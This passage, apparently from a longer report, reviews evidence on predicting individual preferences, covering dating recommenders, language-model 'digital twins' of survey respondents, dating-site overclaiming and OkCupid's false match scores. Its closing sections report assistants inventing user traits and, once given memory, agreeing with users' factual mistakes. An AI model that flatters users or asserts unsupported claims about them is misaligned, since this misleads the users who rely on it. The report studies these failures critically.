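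Someone can rate hundreds of films or chatbot answers, but few people have had more than a handful of serious relationships. Even an evening of speed dating provides only about a dozen judgements. If each were as informative as one of Ann's comparisons between drafts, 12 of them would narrow the range in the earlier example only from 13%–98% to about 21%–97%. Ann also can't repeat a first meeting to find out how much of her reaction was noise.

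Ann's history is also selective, because most of the people she meets have already passed her own filters or those of a dating app. The less these people differ in a feature, the more uncertain the estimate of her weight for that feature. If the men she meets vary half as much in ambition as men in general, she has to meet four times as many for the system to estimate her weight for ambition equally well.

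More data on a woman's past choices would not help if the features can't describe what she reacts to. If mate evaluation theory is right, a system could learn exactly how much she values each feature from her choices about a thousand men and still miss most of what she particularly likes about another man.

Learned features offer a way to test this. If many women rate the same men, a system can infer a trait that no questionnaire measures, such as a way of speaking, from the ratings alone. It could predict Ann's rating of X from other women's ratings of X and her own ratings of other men. If it succeeded on ratings held out of the training data, features would explain more of the pair-specific effect than the theory allows. Failure would support the theory only if each woman had rated enough men, and a dozen dates each is probably too few.

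### When both people have to say yes

A film service only has to predict whether Ann will like a film, but a dating service also has to predict whether the other person will like Ann. Systems that predict both reactions are called reciprocal recommenders. They usually learn two models, one for how much Ann will like candidate X and one for how much X will like Ann, and then combine the two predictions. The table shows three ways to combine them for two candidates.

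| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Ann likes him | 90% | 50% |
| Probability that he likes Ann | 10% | 50% |
| Ordinary average | 50% | 50% |
| Product | 9% | 25% |
| Harmonic mean | 18% | 50% |

The ordinary average gives the two men the same score, although a match with Y is much more likely. If the reactions of the two people in a pair are independent given the system's predictions, the product is the probability that both say yes. The harmonic mean, which is twice the product divided by the sum, also gives a low score to any pair in which one person is unlikely to be interested.

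In 2010 Luiz Pizzato and colleagues used data from a large dating website to test RECON, a recommender that inferred people's preferences from the messages they had sent. Recommendations led to a positive response more often when they took both people's preferences into account than when they considered only those of the person receiving the recommendation. In 2019 James Neve and Iván Palomares applied learned features to online dating, using separate models to predict how much each person would like the other. They found that the formula used to combine the two predictions significantly affected the results.

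As in the earlier tests that predicted mutual choices, these successes may not come from compatibility. Researchers should compare a reciprocal recommender with one that uses only each person's popularity and selectivity. Recommending popular people to everyone can also overload them with attention, so a good forecast for one pair doesn't guarantee good results for the whole site.

Likes and replies to messages are also reactions to a profile. A service can collect thousands of them and become good at predicting whose profile Ann will like and who will like hers. But people's stated preferences predicted their reactions to profiles and largely failed to predict their reactions to each other once they met. Preferences learned from likes and replies could fail in the same way. To learn about attraction in person, the service would need reports from both people after their dates, and Ann can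 look at far more profiles than she can go on dates.

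## Language models that stand in for a particular person

The systems in the last section learn from choices between options. A language model can also work from what Ann has said about herself, such as in an interview or a long survey, and can answer questions that nobody has asked her. A digital twin is a language model given data about a real person and instructed to answer as that person would. If Ann had a good twin, her assistant could ask it about X before she met him. Researchers have mostly tested twins on survey questions, where they can compare each twin's answers with the real person's.

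### Building and scoring a twin

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public dataset for building twins. A group of 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three weekly sessions in early 2025. The questions covered their background, personality, reasoning skills and attitudes to money and risk. They also included classic experiments on errors of judgement and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. The researchers set aside 88 questions from the experiments and the purchase decisions. They put each person's other answers into a prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the 88 questions as that person. In a fourth session, the participants answered those 88 questions again.

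The researchers scored each answer as follows:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

A twin, meaning a model that stands in for a particular person, has an accuracy of 1 on a yes-or-no question if its answer matches the person's and 0 if it doesn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%. People's own second answers scored 81.7% against their first, so the twins were about 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers.

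In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins from interviews with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society, and the researchers put the transcripts into the prompts. In the 2024 version of the study, the twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives a figure of about 70% for twins that had only demographic facts, such as age and sex.

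These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because a twin can score well without any information about the person. In the study by Toubia and colleagues, random answers were 59.2% accurate, which is 72% of people's consistency with themselves.

### Accurate twins that are all the same

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 9, and each has a "twin" that always gives the average answer.

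| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Cat | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Each twin | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The twins are 92% accurate. For each person, the twin's three answers also correlate with the real ones at 0.94 or more, because certain questions get higher answers from everyone. Yet the twins are identical, so they contain no information about how Ann differs from Ben. Researchers can detect this only by correlating the twins' answers with the real ones across people, one question at a time. Here that correlation counts as zero for every question.

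Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that Park and colleagues calculated their correlations across questions. Peng and Gui's team ran a much broader test that also measured correlations across people. They invited the people from Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The studies drew 1,784 participants, and GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions.

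| What the model had | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model with nothing about the person still has a small correlation because some people saw different versions of a question.

The model was 0.119 more accurate than random answers when given a person's full record, but 0.105 of that gain required no information about the person. Fourteen demographic facts added another 0.012. The hundreds of other answers in the record added only 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

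The full record improved the correlation more, but 0.197 is still low. If answers follow bell curves, a twin with this correlation would correctly predict which of two people will give the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% for demographics alone. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own answers.

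Accuracy and correlation can diverge because accuracy measures how close each prediction is to the person's answer, while correlation measures how well the predictions track differences between people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs miss by one point per person, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. In the real data for this question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

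### Why the average answer beats the twins

Ahn and colleagues reconstructed Toubia and colleagues' scoring and found that giving everyone the average answer scored higher than the twins did. This baseline reached 92.6% of people's consistency with themselves, compared with 89.0% for the twins. It has an advantage, though, because it uses answers that other people have already given to the same question.

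The twins do contain some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions in Peng and colleagues' data to other people in the same study, the variance explained after subtracting each question's average answer fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%. The twins lose to the baseline partly because their answers vary too much for how little information they contain. Let r be the correlation across people on a question, and let s be the spread of the twins' answers as a fraction of the spread of people's answers. If the twins are right about the average, then:

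twins' squared error / baseline's squared error = 1 + s² − 2rs

The twins beat the baseline only if s is less than 2r. In Peng and colleagues' best setting, the average correlation (r) was 0.23 and the typical spread (s) was 0.63, which makes the twins' squared error about 10% larger than the baseline's. Moving every prediction towards the average until s equals r would make their error about 5% smaller than the baseline's. In practice, the twins' average prediction also differs from the true average, typically by about a third of a standard deviation, which adds further error.

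Someone who wants only a population average may not need digital twins that capture differences between people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that twins can reproduce the average effects of experiments while revealing little about which people differ from the average. Researchers can use some human answers to correct an error in the average, but this correction can't add information about individuals that the predictions lacked. An assistant needs that information to predict what a particular person thinks.

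### Most of what the twins miss is signal

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the correlations were low because people's answers are mostly noise. They used the 49 Twin-2K-500 questions that had ordered answers and were asked twice. They subtracted the average answer to each question and split what was left into the parts below.

| Part of the remaining variance | Size | Share the twins recover | Share the person's own earlier answers recover |
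|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-specific effect | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Rater effect | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Noise | 38.8% | | |

Of the variance in people's answers, 61.2% is stable, and the twins explain 5.3% of the total. About 56 of the 95 percentage points they leave unexplained are therefore stable, and the other 39 come from people answering inconsistently. Since most of what the twins miss is stable, better predictions are possible in principle.

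The 58% for people's earlier answers is about as high as a single noisy answer can reach. The average of two earlier answers would recover about 75% of the pair-specific part, by the reasoning in the section on noise. But these are answers to the same question, so they don't show that anyone could predict Ann's opinion from her answers to other questions.

Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the same records the twins had used, to find out how much information the other answers contain about the target answer. For each target question, they trained the regression on one group's records and answers, then used it to predict the answers of people outside that group.

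| | Twins | Ridge regression on the same records | Stable variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 15.4% | 61.2% |
| Peng and colleagues' studies | 4.4% | 9.0% | Unknown |

The comparison shows that the records in Twin-2K-500 contain about three times as much usable information about individuals as the twins extracted. It doesn't show that regression is the better method for a new question, because the regression could learn from hundreds of other people that thrifty people tend to reject a certain product, while the language model had to infer this from its general knowledge.

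The regression explains 15.4%, and 61.2% is stable, which leaves about 46 percentage points that nobody has shown the records can predict. Data from more people, a more flexible model, or different facts about each person might help. Some of this gap may be tied to the particular question, much as mate evaluation theory says most of Patty's liking for Tomás is tied to Tomás.

### Why policy questions are easier

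The twins did much better on some questions than on others. Ahn and colleagues compared three sets of questions: ten asking whether people supported certain policies, ten asking them to estimate what share of the public supported the same policies, and the 29 other questions. The figures are percentages of the variance left within each set after subtracting the average answers.

| Questions | Pair-specific effect | Recovered by the twins | Recovered by earlier answers |
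|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for a policy | 55.7% | 13.4% | 38.8% |
| Estimated public support | 33.9% | 1.5% | 15.8% |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7% | 0.4% | 25.6% |

The twins recovered about a quarter of the pair-specific effect for people's own policy views, but less than a hundredth for the other 29 questions. People had stable individual answers to those 29 questions too, so noise doesn't explain the difference.

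The most likely explanation is that the records contain information closely related to the policy questions, including each person's party, ideology and religion. A language model has also learned from a great deal of text what conservatives and liberals tend to think about immigration or taxes. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in predictions GPT-3 had made for an American election survey. The predictions explained 19% of the differences between people in party identification and 21% in ideology, but only 0.05% in patriotism.

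Many of the other questions came from experiments on judgement, such as how good a doctor's decision was or how attractive a gamble looks, and few facts in the record bear directly on these. The twins also tend to give the same sensible answer where people differ. Toubia and colleagues found that about 45% of people, but only 4% of the twins, refused a vaccine that could itself kill but was less dangerous than the flu it prevented. Every twin picked the safer of two lotteries, while people were divided. Ahn and colleagues caution that their comparison can't establish whether the records lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it. Running the ridge regression separately on the 29 questions would help settle this.

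People's answers to a question may be hard to predict even when it is about politics. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others. Their studies included less familiar questions, such as what people think of donors who give to both parties. A person's own party affiliation may do little to predict their answers to such questions. Even where digital twins rank people well, they can be wrong about the overall level of support. About 45% of the people in Twin-2K-500 supported more deportations, while 74% of their twins opposed them.

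The best correlations come from a study whose records and test questions were especially closely related. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a large German household survey. They randomly set aside 183 of its questions and gave three open models up to 766 of each person's other answers. With all of these answers, the best average correlation across people was 0.59. One model was 10.8 percentage points more accurate with the full record than with no information about the person, compared with a gain of 1.4 points in Peng and colleagues' studies.

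But only about 4% of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most covered topics such as work, housing, income and migration, where one fact often implies another. If Ann's record shows that she is a full-time student, her twin can predict a good deal about her income. Whether she will like X is harder to predict, because her record may contain nothing that implies the answer.

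### Richer records and newer models

More information about a person helps, but with quickly diminishing returns. In Peng and colleagues' studies, Ahn and colleagues found that the model explained 0.1% of the differences between people when it had no information about them, 2.2% when it had their demographics and 4.4% when it had their full record. With demographics alone, the model recovered none of the rater effect, and the part of the pair-specific effect it recovered was 3.1% of the variance. The hundreds of extra answers in the full record raised these figures to about 1.6% and 4.3%. Demographics alone recovered almost three quarters as much of the pair-specific effect as the full record.

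With the full record, other models of the same generation explained less than GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 at 2.2%, Gemini 3 Pro at 2.8% and DeepSeek at 3.4%. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, explained only 0.2% from a summary of each person. The differences between the models are small compared with the share that all of them left unexplained.

Park and colleagues ran the main test of a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, in a revised version of the interview study. This time they also reported how often guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right.

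| Prediction of General Social Survey answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Twins with both kinds of data beat the most common answer by 13.5 points, two thirds of the gap between that baseline and how often people agree with themselves. A twin based only on what most people think couldn't do this. These twins' answers also matched their own person's more often (73%) than they matched those of a simulation with no information about anyone (64%). Twins with only demographics matched their own person less often (61%) than they matched the simulation (75%). This is the best evidence so far that a language model can stand in for a particular person on some questions.

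The newer model is probably not the main reason for the better results, since Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, reached 69.0% with the same interviews and surveys. The questions matter more. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that largely repeated something in the interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, a twin can infer that someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work.

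The same twins poorly predicted people's choices in games with real money, such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour when money is at stake. The model, people and interviews were the same as for the survey questions, so success on those questions doesn't carry over to every kind of answer.

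The interviews could have been much shorter. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey questions fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a list of its main facts lowered accuracy to 68.7%, so the twins' accuracy depended little on how people talked.

Material that people wrote for other purposes may be less useful than answers to an interviewer's questions. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had models read a person's Facebook posts and then fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. Including the posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and adding more posts did not steadily reduce the error. The models did best for people with average personalities, for whom a guess near the middle of the scale is usually close. The study used older models,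 including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and newer ones might predict better from the same posts.

### Selecting the relevant answers

If the records contain more than the twins use, one remedy is to select the answers relevant to each question. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tried this on the purchase decisions in Twin-2K-500. Its program tested possible explanations for the decisions on 20 people and 20 products and kept two. These were how carefully someone limits their spending and whether they avoid common brands. The program then replaced each person's full record with their answers to seven questions about these, and a rule for when to use the answers.

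The researchers tested this on 30 other people and 20 other products. The accuracy of the small model GPT-5.4-nano rose from 57.3% to 62.3% against people's first answers and from 55.8% to 62.6% against their second. Larger models, including GPT-5.4, did not consistently beat the small model when both had the full record. Seven well-chosen answers therefore helped at least as much as a more powerful model. People's own two answers agreed 85.0% of the time, so there was still much room for improvement.

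A more general method had a smaller effect. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a model rewrite each person's record as a profile of their background, how they make decisions and what they value. For 100 people, this raised the accuracy of two small GPT-5.4 models by about 1.2 percentage points over the original record. The gain was mostly on purchase decisions, and most of it came from adding what people value to the profile. When all 17 tasks counted equally, the overall gain remained significant for only one of the two models.

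Both studies measured accuracy, which also rises when a model better predicts the typical answer. If the original twins bought too many products, for example, making them all buy less would raise accuracy without capturing any differences between people. Subtracting each product's average answer before scoring would show how much of the improvement came from predicting individual differences.

### Training on other people's answers

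Researchers have also tried fine-tuning, which trains the model itself on people's real answers. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the answers in Twin-2K-500 and then tested it on their new studies. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But Ahn and colleagues found that the pair-specific effect it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance, so although the twins differed more from each other, their differences matched those between the real people less often. By the formula above, twins with a spread of 93% need a correlation of at least 0.47 to beat the average answer, and the correlation for these twins was far lower.

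Toubia and colleagues' fine-tuned model did even worse on this measure. They had trained GPT-4.1-mini lightly on data from 500 people, and its recovery of the pair-specific effect fell from 5.7% to 0.5%. The twins lost nearly everything they had captured about question-specific opinions, but overall accuracy, the usual score, dropped only from 71.7% to 69.6%.

Fine-tuning can improve predictions when the training data include other people's answers to the target questions. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B this way, and its accuracy for people outside the training data rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Claude Opus 5.5 achieved without such training. The same training with only demographics gave 62.2%, so the model still needed detailed information about each person. Like the ridge regression, the fine-tuned model could learn how people's records relate to their answers to a particular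 question.

This advantage can disappear when the question is new. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science studies. It explained 7.6% of the differences between people in those studies but only 0.7% in 40 studies outside the training data, where an ordinary model explained 1.8%. Fine-tuning may therefore suit a company that has asked thousands of customers a question and wants to predict the answers of those who skipped it. It is less promising for a question about X that nobody else has answered.

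Even training on the right questions doesn't guarantee that a model learns about individuals. In the games with real money, Park and colleagues' fine-tuned models had smaller errors than any of the other twins (0.24 to 0.25, compared with at least 0.27) by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

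## Claims to know what a user wants, and the evidence behind them

A model that makes almost the same prediction for everyone can still score well, so a company may sincerely believe that its system can predict what each customer wants. Dating companies claimed this long before language models existed, and researchers and a regulator have examined their evidence.

### What dating services can claim

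In *Online Dating*, Finkel, Eastwick and colleagues (2012) divided what dating sites offer into three services: access to potential partners, communication before meeting, and matching, in which an algorithm picks people who should suit the customer particularly well. They found benefits in the first two. Access helps people who would otherwise meet few partners, and exchanging a few messages can help two people decide whether to meet. A site might also be able to exclude people who make poor partners for anyone, which would be a good use of the target effect.

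Finkel and colleagues found no compelling evidence that dating sites' matching leads to better relationships than other ways of pairing people. Most algorithms relied on similarity, which matters less to a relationship than people have long assumed. Sites also have no data on what a couple will go through later or how they will cope with it. The researchers therefore thought that data collected before two people know of each other could explain only a very small share of how their relationship turns out. The 2017 speed-dating study supports their doubts about matching, but Finkel and Eastwick co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support.

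Finkel and colleagues knew of no study that had randomly assigned single people either to use a matching service or to look for a partner in their own way. Even that study would not separate the benefits of matching from those of access to potential partners. A better test would introduce half of a site's customers to people the algorithm chose and the other half to people picked at random from those who pass the same filters. Everyone would be told that the algorithm had chosen. Introducing a third group to the site's most popular members would show whether the algorithm was picking compatible partners or just popular ones.

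In July 2017, a poster on the London Underground advertised eHarmony's "scientifically proven matching system". The UK's Advertising Standards Authority ruled the claim misleading; IBTimes UK's *Can science help find love?* dates the ruling to 3 January 2018. eHarmony said it had built its algorithm from data on more than 50,000 married couples in 23 countries, and it submitted two published studies.

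The first study surveyed 19,131 married Americans. Those who had met through eHarmony were the most satisfied on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their marriages had ended less often than those of people who had met on other dating sites, but more often than those of people who had met through email, online communities or blogs. The second study found that eHarmony couples had better marriages than couples who had met offline. But the eHarmony couples had told the company about their engagement or marriage after it offered incentives for doing so, and happy couples are probably more likely to respond.

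Both studies also left out everyone who had used the site without marrying. Suppose two sites each have 1,000 users, and 10 users of the first end up in very happy marriages while 100 users of the second end up in fairly happy ones. A survey of married couples would favour the first site. The regulator objected that neither study showed whether eHarmony's users were more likely to find lasting love than people who didn't use it. It concluded only that the company lacked evidence for its claim, not that the system fails. eHarmony "respectfully" disagreed, according to The Irish Times' *Success of online dating is not 'scientifically proven'* (2018).

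Newer services use AI to interview their customers. The South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco who talked for about 15 minutes with an AI voice on the dating app Known. It asked about her upbringing, her past relationships and how serious a relationship she wanted. Weeks later the app offered her a match, with a written summary of why the two might be compatible. He was not her type, and she didn't want to pay $15 to meet him. One customer's experience, good or bad, doesn't show how well the service works on average.

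An interview may work well for learning a customer's filters, such as whether she wants children. But it takes place before she has met the other person, so it faces the same difficulty as the speed-dating questionnaires. A service could still be valuable if all it did was introduce people who pass each other's filters and encourage them to go on a date they would otherwise have put off. To claim more than this, a company should report the share of all its introductions after which both people wanted to meet again, and compare it with the share for random introductions presented in the same way.

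### Why overclaiming goes unnoticed

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality description, but told each of them it was based on a test they had taken. Most thought it described them well. Psychologists call this the Forer effect or Barnum effect. A statement such as "you value honesty, but you take time to trust people" fits almost everyone, and each reader can think of personal examples. It is accurate in the same way as the average-answer baseline, which makes the same prediction for everyone.

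People also find invented predictions convincing when they think an AI made them. In an experiment reported in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people played an investment game and then read predictions about their future investing. The researchers had made up all the predictions but attributed them to AI, astrology and personality psychology. In the reference group, people rated the validity of favourable AI predictions at about 5.1 out of 7. Ratings were 1.2 points lower for unfavourable predictions and 0.7 points lower for astrology. The researchers found no evidence that analytic thinkers were more sceptical.

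The experiment shows that a high rating from users is weak evidence that a prediction is based on anything. It included no genuine predictions, so it can't show whether people would have found those more convincing. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) suggests that people find positive predictions more believable partly because they fit how people see themselves and what they hope for. Ann may accept "You will like him" more readily than a warning because it is good news.

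People also remember and publicise successful predictions more than failed ones. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines people in China who ask chatbots to tell their fortunes. They tend to remember the details that turned out right and forget or explain away the rest, and they are more likely to post about an astonishing success than a dull failure. A matchmaker's published success stories would have the same bias even if every story were true.

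Satisfaction with advice is also a poor measure of its accuracy. In *Do LLMs Give Good Romantic Relationship Advice?*, people were highly satisfied with language models' advice, and those who were more satisfied also thought the models were more reliable. But people can be satisfied with advice because it is supportive, even if it is wrong.

Users may also respond to an assistant in ways that have little to do with personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some models used earlier conversations or a survey about the person, while others had no personal information. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, not from personalisation. A company that studied only its personalised product could easily have attributed those changes to personalisation.

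Automated tests can go wrong in a similar way. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. On a ten-point scale, an AI judge scored its answers at 1.78 for personalisation, compared with 0.81 for ordinary answers. Both scores are very low, but pretending to know the user more than doubled the score.

Spohn and colleagues tested personalisation on artificial users, randomly assigning a preferred style to each kind of user. Enthusiastic users might prefer persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next. Any style the judge favours therefore helps as often as it hurts, and a model that ignores the user wins half the time on average. Excluding ties, the best method outperformed an unpersonalised model for about 64% of users.

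### OkCupid's false match scores

A claim about compatibility can also change what people do. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) describes a test of this at OkCupid, the dating site Rudder co-founded. OkCupid showed users a "match percentage" based on their answers to questions such as whether they liked horror films or would allow a gun in their home (WNYC Studios, *An Imperfect Match*).

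*OKCupid* (Malysz, 2016) explains how the dating site calculates a match percentage. Users say which answers they want from a partner and rate each question's importance from 0 to 250 points. Suppose Ann gives one question 250 points and another 10, and Bob gives the answer she wants only to the first. He earns 250 of 260 points, or 96%. If Ann earns 50% of Bob's points, their match is √(0.96 × 0.50), or 69%, before the site lowers it to account for how few questions they have both answered. A 90% match therefore means that two people earned most of each other's points, not that they have a 90% chance of liking each other.

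In the test, OkCupid told some pairs whose true match was 30% that it was 90%, and some whose true match was 90% that it was 30%. It counted an exchange of four messages as a conversation. The table combines the figures from Malysz and Refinery29 (2014).

| True match | Match shown | Chance of a first message | Chance that a first message led to a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 14.2% | About 10% |
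| 30% | 90% | 16.9% | 17% |
| 90% | 30% | Not reported | 16% |

For poorly matched pairs, the false score roughly doubled the overall chance of a conversation, from 1.4% to 2.9%. Among pairs who saw a score of 30%, conversations were more common if the true score was 90%, so the algorithm had captured something that users responded to even when the site hid the true score. But this may not have been compatibility, because someone who gives the answers most people want will get high scores with most people.

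Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth". This fits the figures of 17% and 16%, but four messages are weak evidence of whether two people would like each other in person. Readers of Wade (2014) raised this objection and also complained that OkCupid had not published enough data to judge whether the differences were due to chance. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference between 10% and 17% if each group had sent 500 first messages, but a plausible one if each had sent 100.

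People may also keep talking because they trust the site, even when they don't enjoy the conversation. One reader of Rudder's post recalled staying on two-hour dates with matches of over 90% who bored her, hoping things would improve. OkCupid had previously reassured itself that its match percentage predicted successful messages and longer conversations. But users could see the percentage, so some of that success may have come from their seeing it.

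Critics objected to the deception. A reader who had run psychology experiments told Rudder that lying to users differs from testing two versions of a page, and suggested that an independent group should review such experiments. In the interview *It's Not OK Cupid*, Zwillich raised the concern that a false low score might have made someone miss a good match. Rudder replied that OkCupid had later told every user who sent a message in the test the correct percentage. By that account, someone who sent no message because of the false score might never have found out.

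### Assistants that go beyond what they know

An AI assistant can overclaim without anyone intending it to, because users ask for personal answers and the model fills in missing details. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users. The models then did six tasks for each user, including writing a dating profile, choosing a gift and describing the user's home. Another model checked every claim about the user against the three facts.

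Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of claims relied on stereotypes or had no basis in the facts. The rate was 27% for the gift and 59% for the description of the home. Some of this is due to the tasks, since nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts without inventing something. The test also counted a guess as unsupported even if it was correct, so the figures show how often models go beyond their evidence, not how often they are wrong. In a dating profile, though, an invented hobby could mislead both the user's matches and any assistant that later reads the profile.

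Invented traits can also build up over time. In a small pilot with two users, most models added about 5 to 15 inferred traits to their memory of the user in each round of conversation. The models that added traits fastest later removed at most 5% of them. They had instructions to preserve earlier traits, so other systems may do better.

Even a true fact about a user can lead to a bad prediction if it is irrelevant. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help her sleep. They asked models whether a stored preference should be ignored, taken into account or allowed to determine the answer. When the right choice was to ignore it, people were right 86% of the time. The four models, all released in 2025 or earlier, were right 6% to 38% of the time, while random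 guessing would be right 33% of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models do worse at this, but the smallest of the four had the lowest score, so the pattern is not clear.

Their remedy is to have the model consider how the user would have phrased the request if she had wanted it to use the preference:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

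Someone who wanted energetic music would be unlikely to ask for help sleeping, so the model sets that preference aside. This method fixed almost 80% of the bad cases the researchers had collected from a commercial assistant.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a memory lowered models' scores on a test of inappropriate personalisation by 26% to 61%. Part of the drop is unsurprising, because a model without a memory can't bring up irrelevant facts from one. But models with a memory also became more likely to agree with users' factual mistakes. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these mistakes fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system. An assistant that remembers a user's opinions may therefore tell the user what they already believe.

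Real users can catch some of these errors if an assistant shows them what it has inferred. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that infers a profile of a scientist from papers the scientist selects. Twenty-one people spent about 45 minutes each checking their profiles, then used the assistant to write reports. They were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. About 18% of their complaints about profiles concerned overclaiming, in which the assistant applied something true of a few papers to the person in general.

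Balepur and colleagues then asked four language models to predict which outputs these users had liked. The users had liked two thirds of the outputs in this test, so predicting "liked" every time would have been right 67% of the time. None of the models did significantly better. A company that relies on such models to check its personalisation could miss most of what bothers its users.

### Do models know when they don't know?

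An assistant that often lacks the relevant information could still be useful if it recognised when that information was missing. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested this by giving models a description of a real person and asking which of two answers that person had preferred. The models also rated their certainty from 1 to 100. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right about choices between chatbot answers in PRISM and about answers to American opinion surveys.

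| | Certainty of 80 or more | Lower certainty | Share of cases with certainty of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 90.8% | 70.3% | 12% |
| Opinion surveys | 80.4% | 60.2% | 16% |

GPT-4 would have been much more accurate if it had abstained whenever its certainty score was below 80, but it would have answered fewer than one question in six. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, had high certainty scores on 97% of the survey questions but answered only 57% of those correctly. Offering the models a "tie" option didn't solve the problem, because they rarely chose it.

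A model can be highly certain of a person's preference while knowing little about them. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with only the least useful fact about each person. On the opinion surveys, GPT-4 was then highly certain in only 10 cases instead of 480, so its certainty there had depended on having more information about the person. On the chatbot answers, it was still highly certain in 92 cases and right in 88% of them. Much of its certainty there probably came from answers that almost anyone would prefer.

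More recent models still have problems with stated confidence. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and predicting a stranger's taste is a hard task. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), models' average confidence in their recommendations stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 and depended more on the model than on the catalogue it was recommending from. The study compared this confidence with whether the recommended items existed, not with whether users liked them. But if a model says it is about 75% confident whatever the task, Ann can learn little about her own case from that number.

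A model's internal probabilities can be more informative after training. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) used two small models to predict whether readers of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given their earlier reactions. They measured calibration by grouping predictions with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct.

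| | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's past share of likes | 59.0% | 6.4 points |
| Larger model, before training | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
| Larger model, after training on other readers | 75.8% | 0.6 points |

Before training, the larger model was on average 72% confident in the predictions it got wrong. Training made it more accurate and much better calibrated. However, the researchers split the training and test data by reader, so the same comments may have appeared in both sets. If so, the model could have learned which comments were popular as well as what each reader liked.

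A model with no information about the readers could also be almost perfectly calibrated here if it gave every comment a 61% chance of a like, because 61% of all reactions were likes.

### Stating a weak prediction

Most people have no feel for what a correlation of 0.20 means. It is easier to understand how often a forecast with that correlation would pick the right option out of two. If predicted and actual liking both follow bell curves and correlate at r, then:

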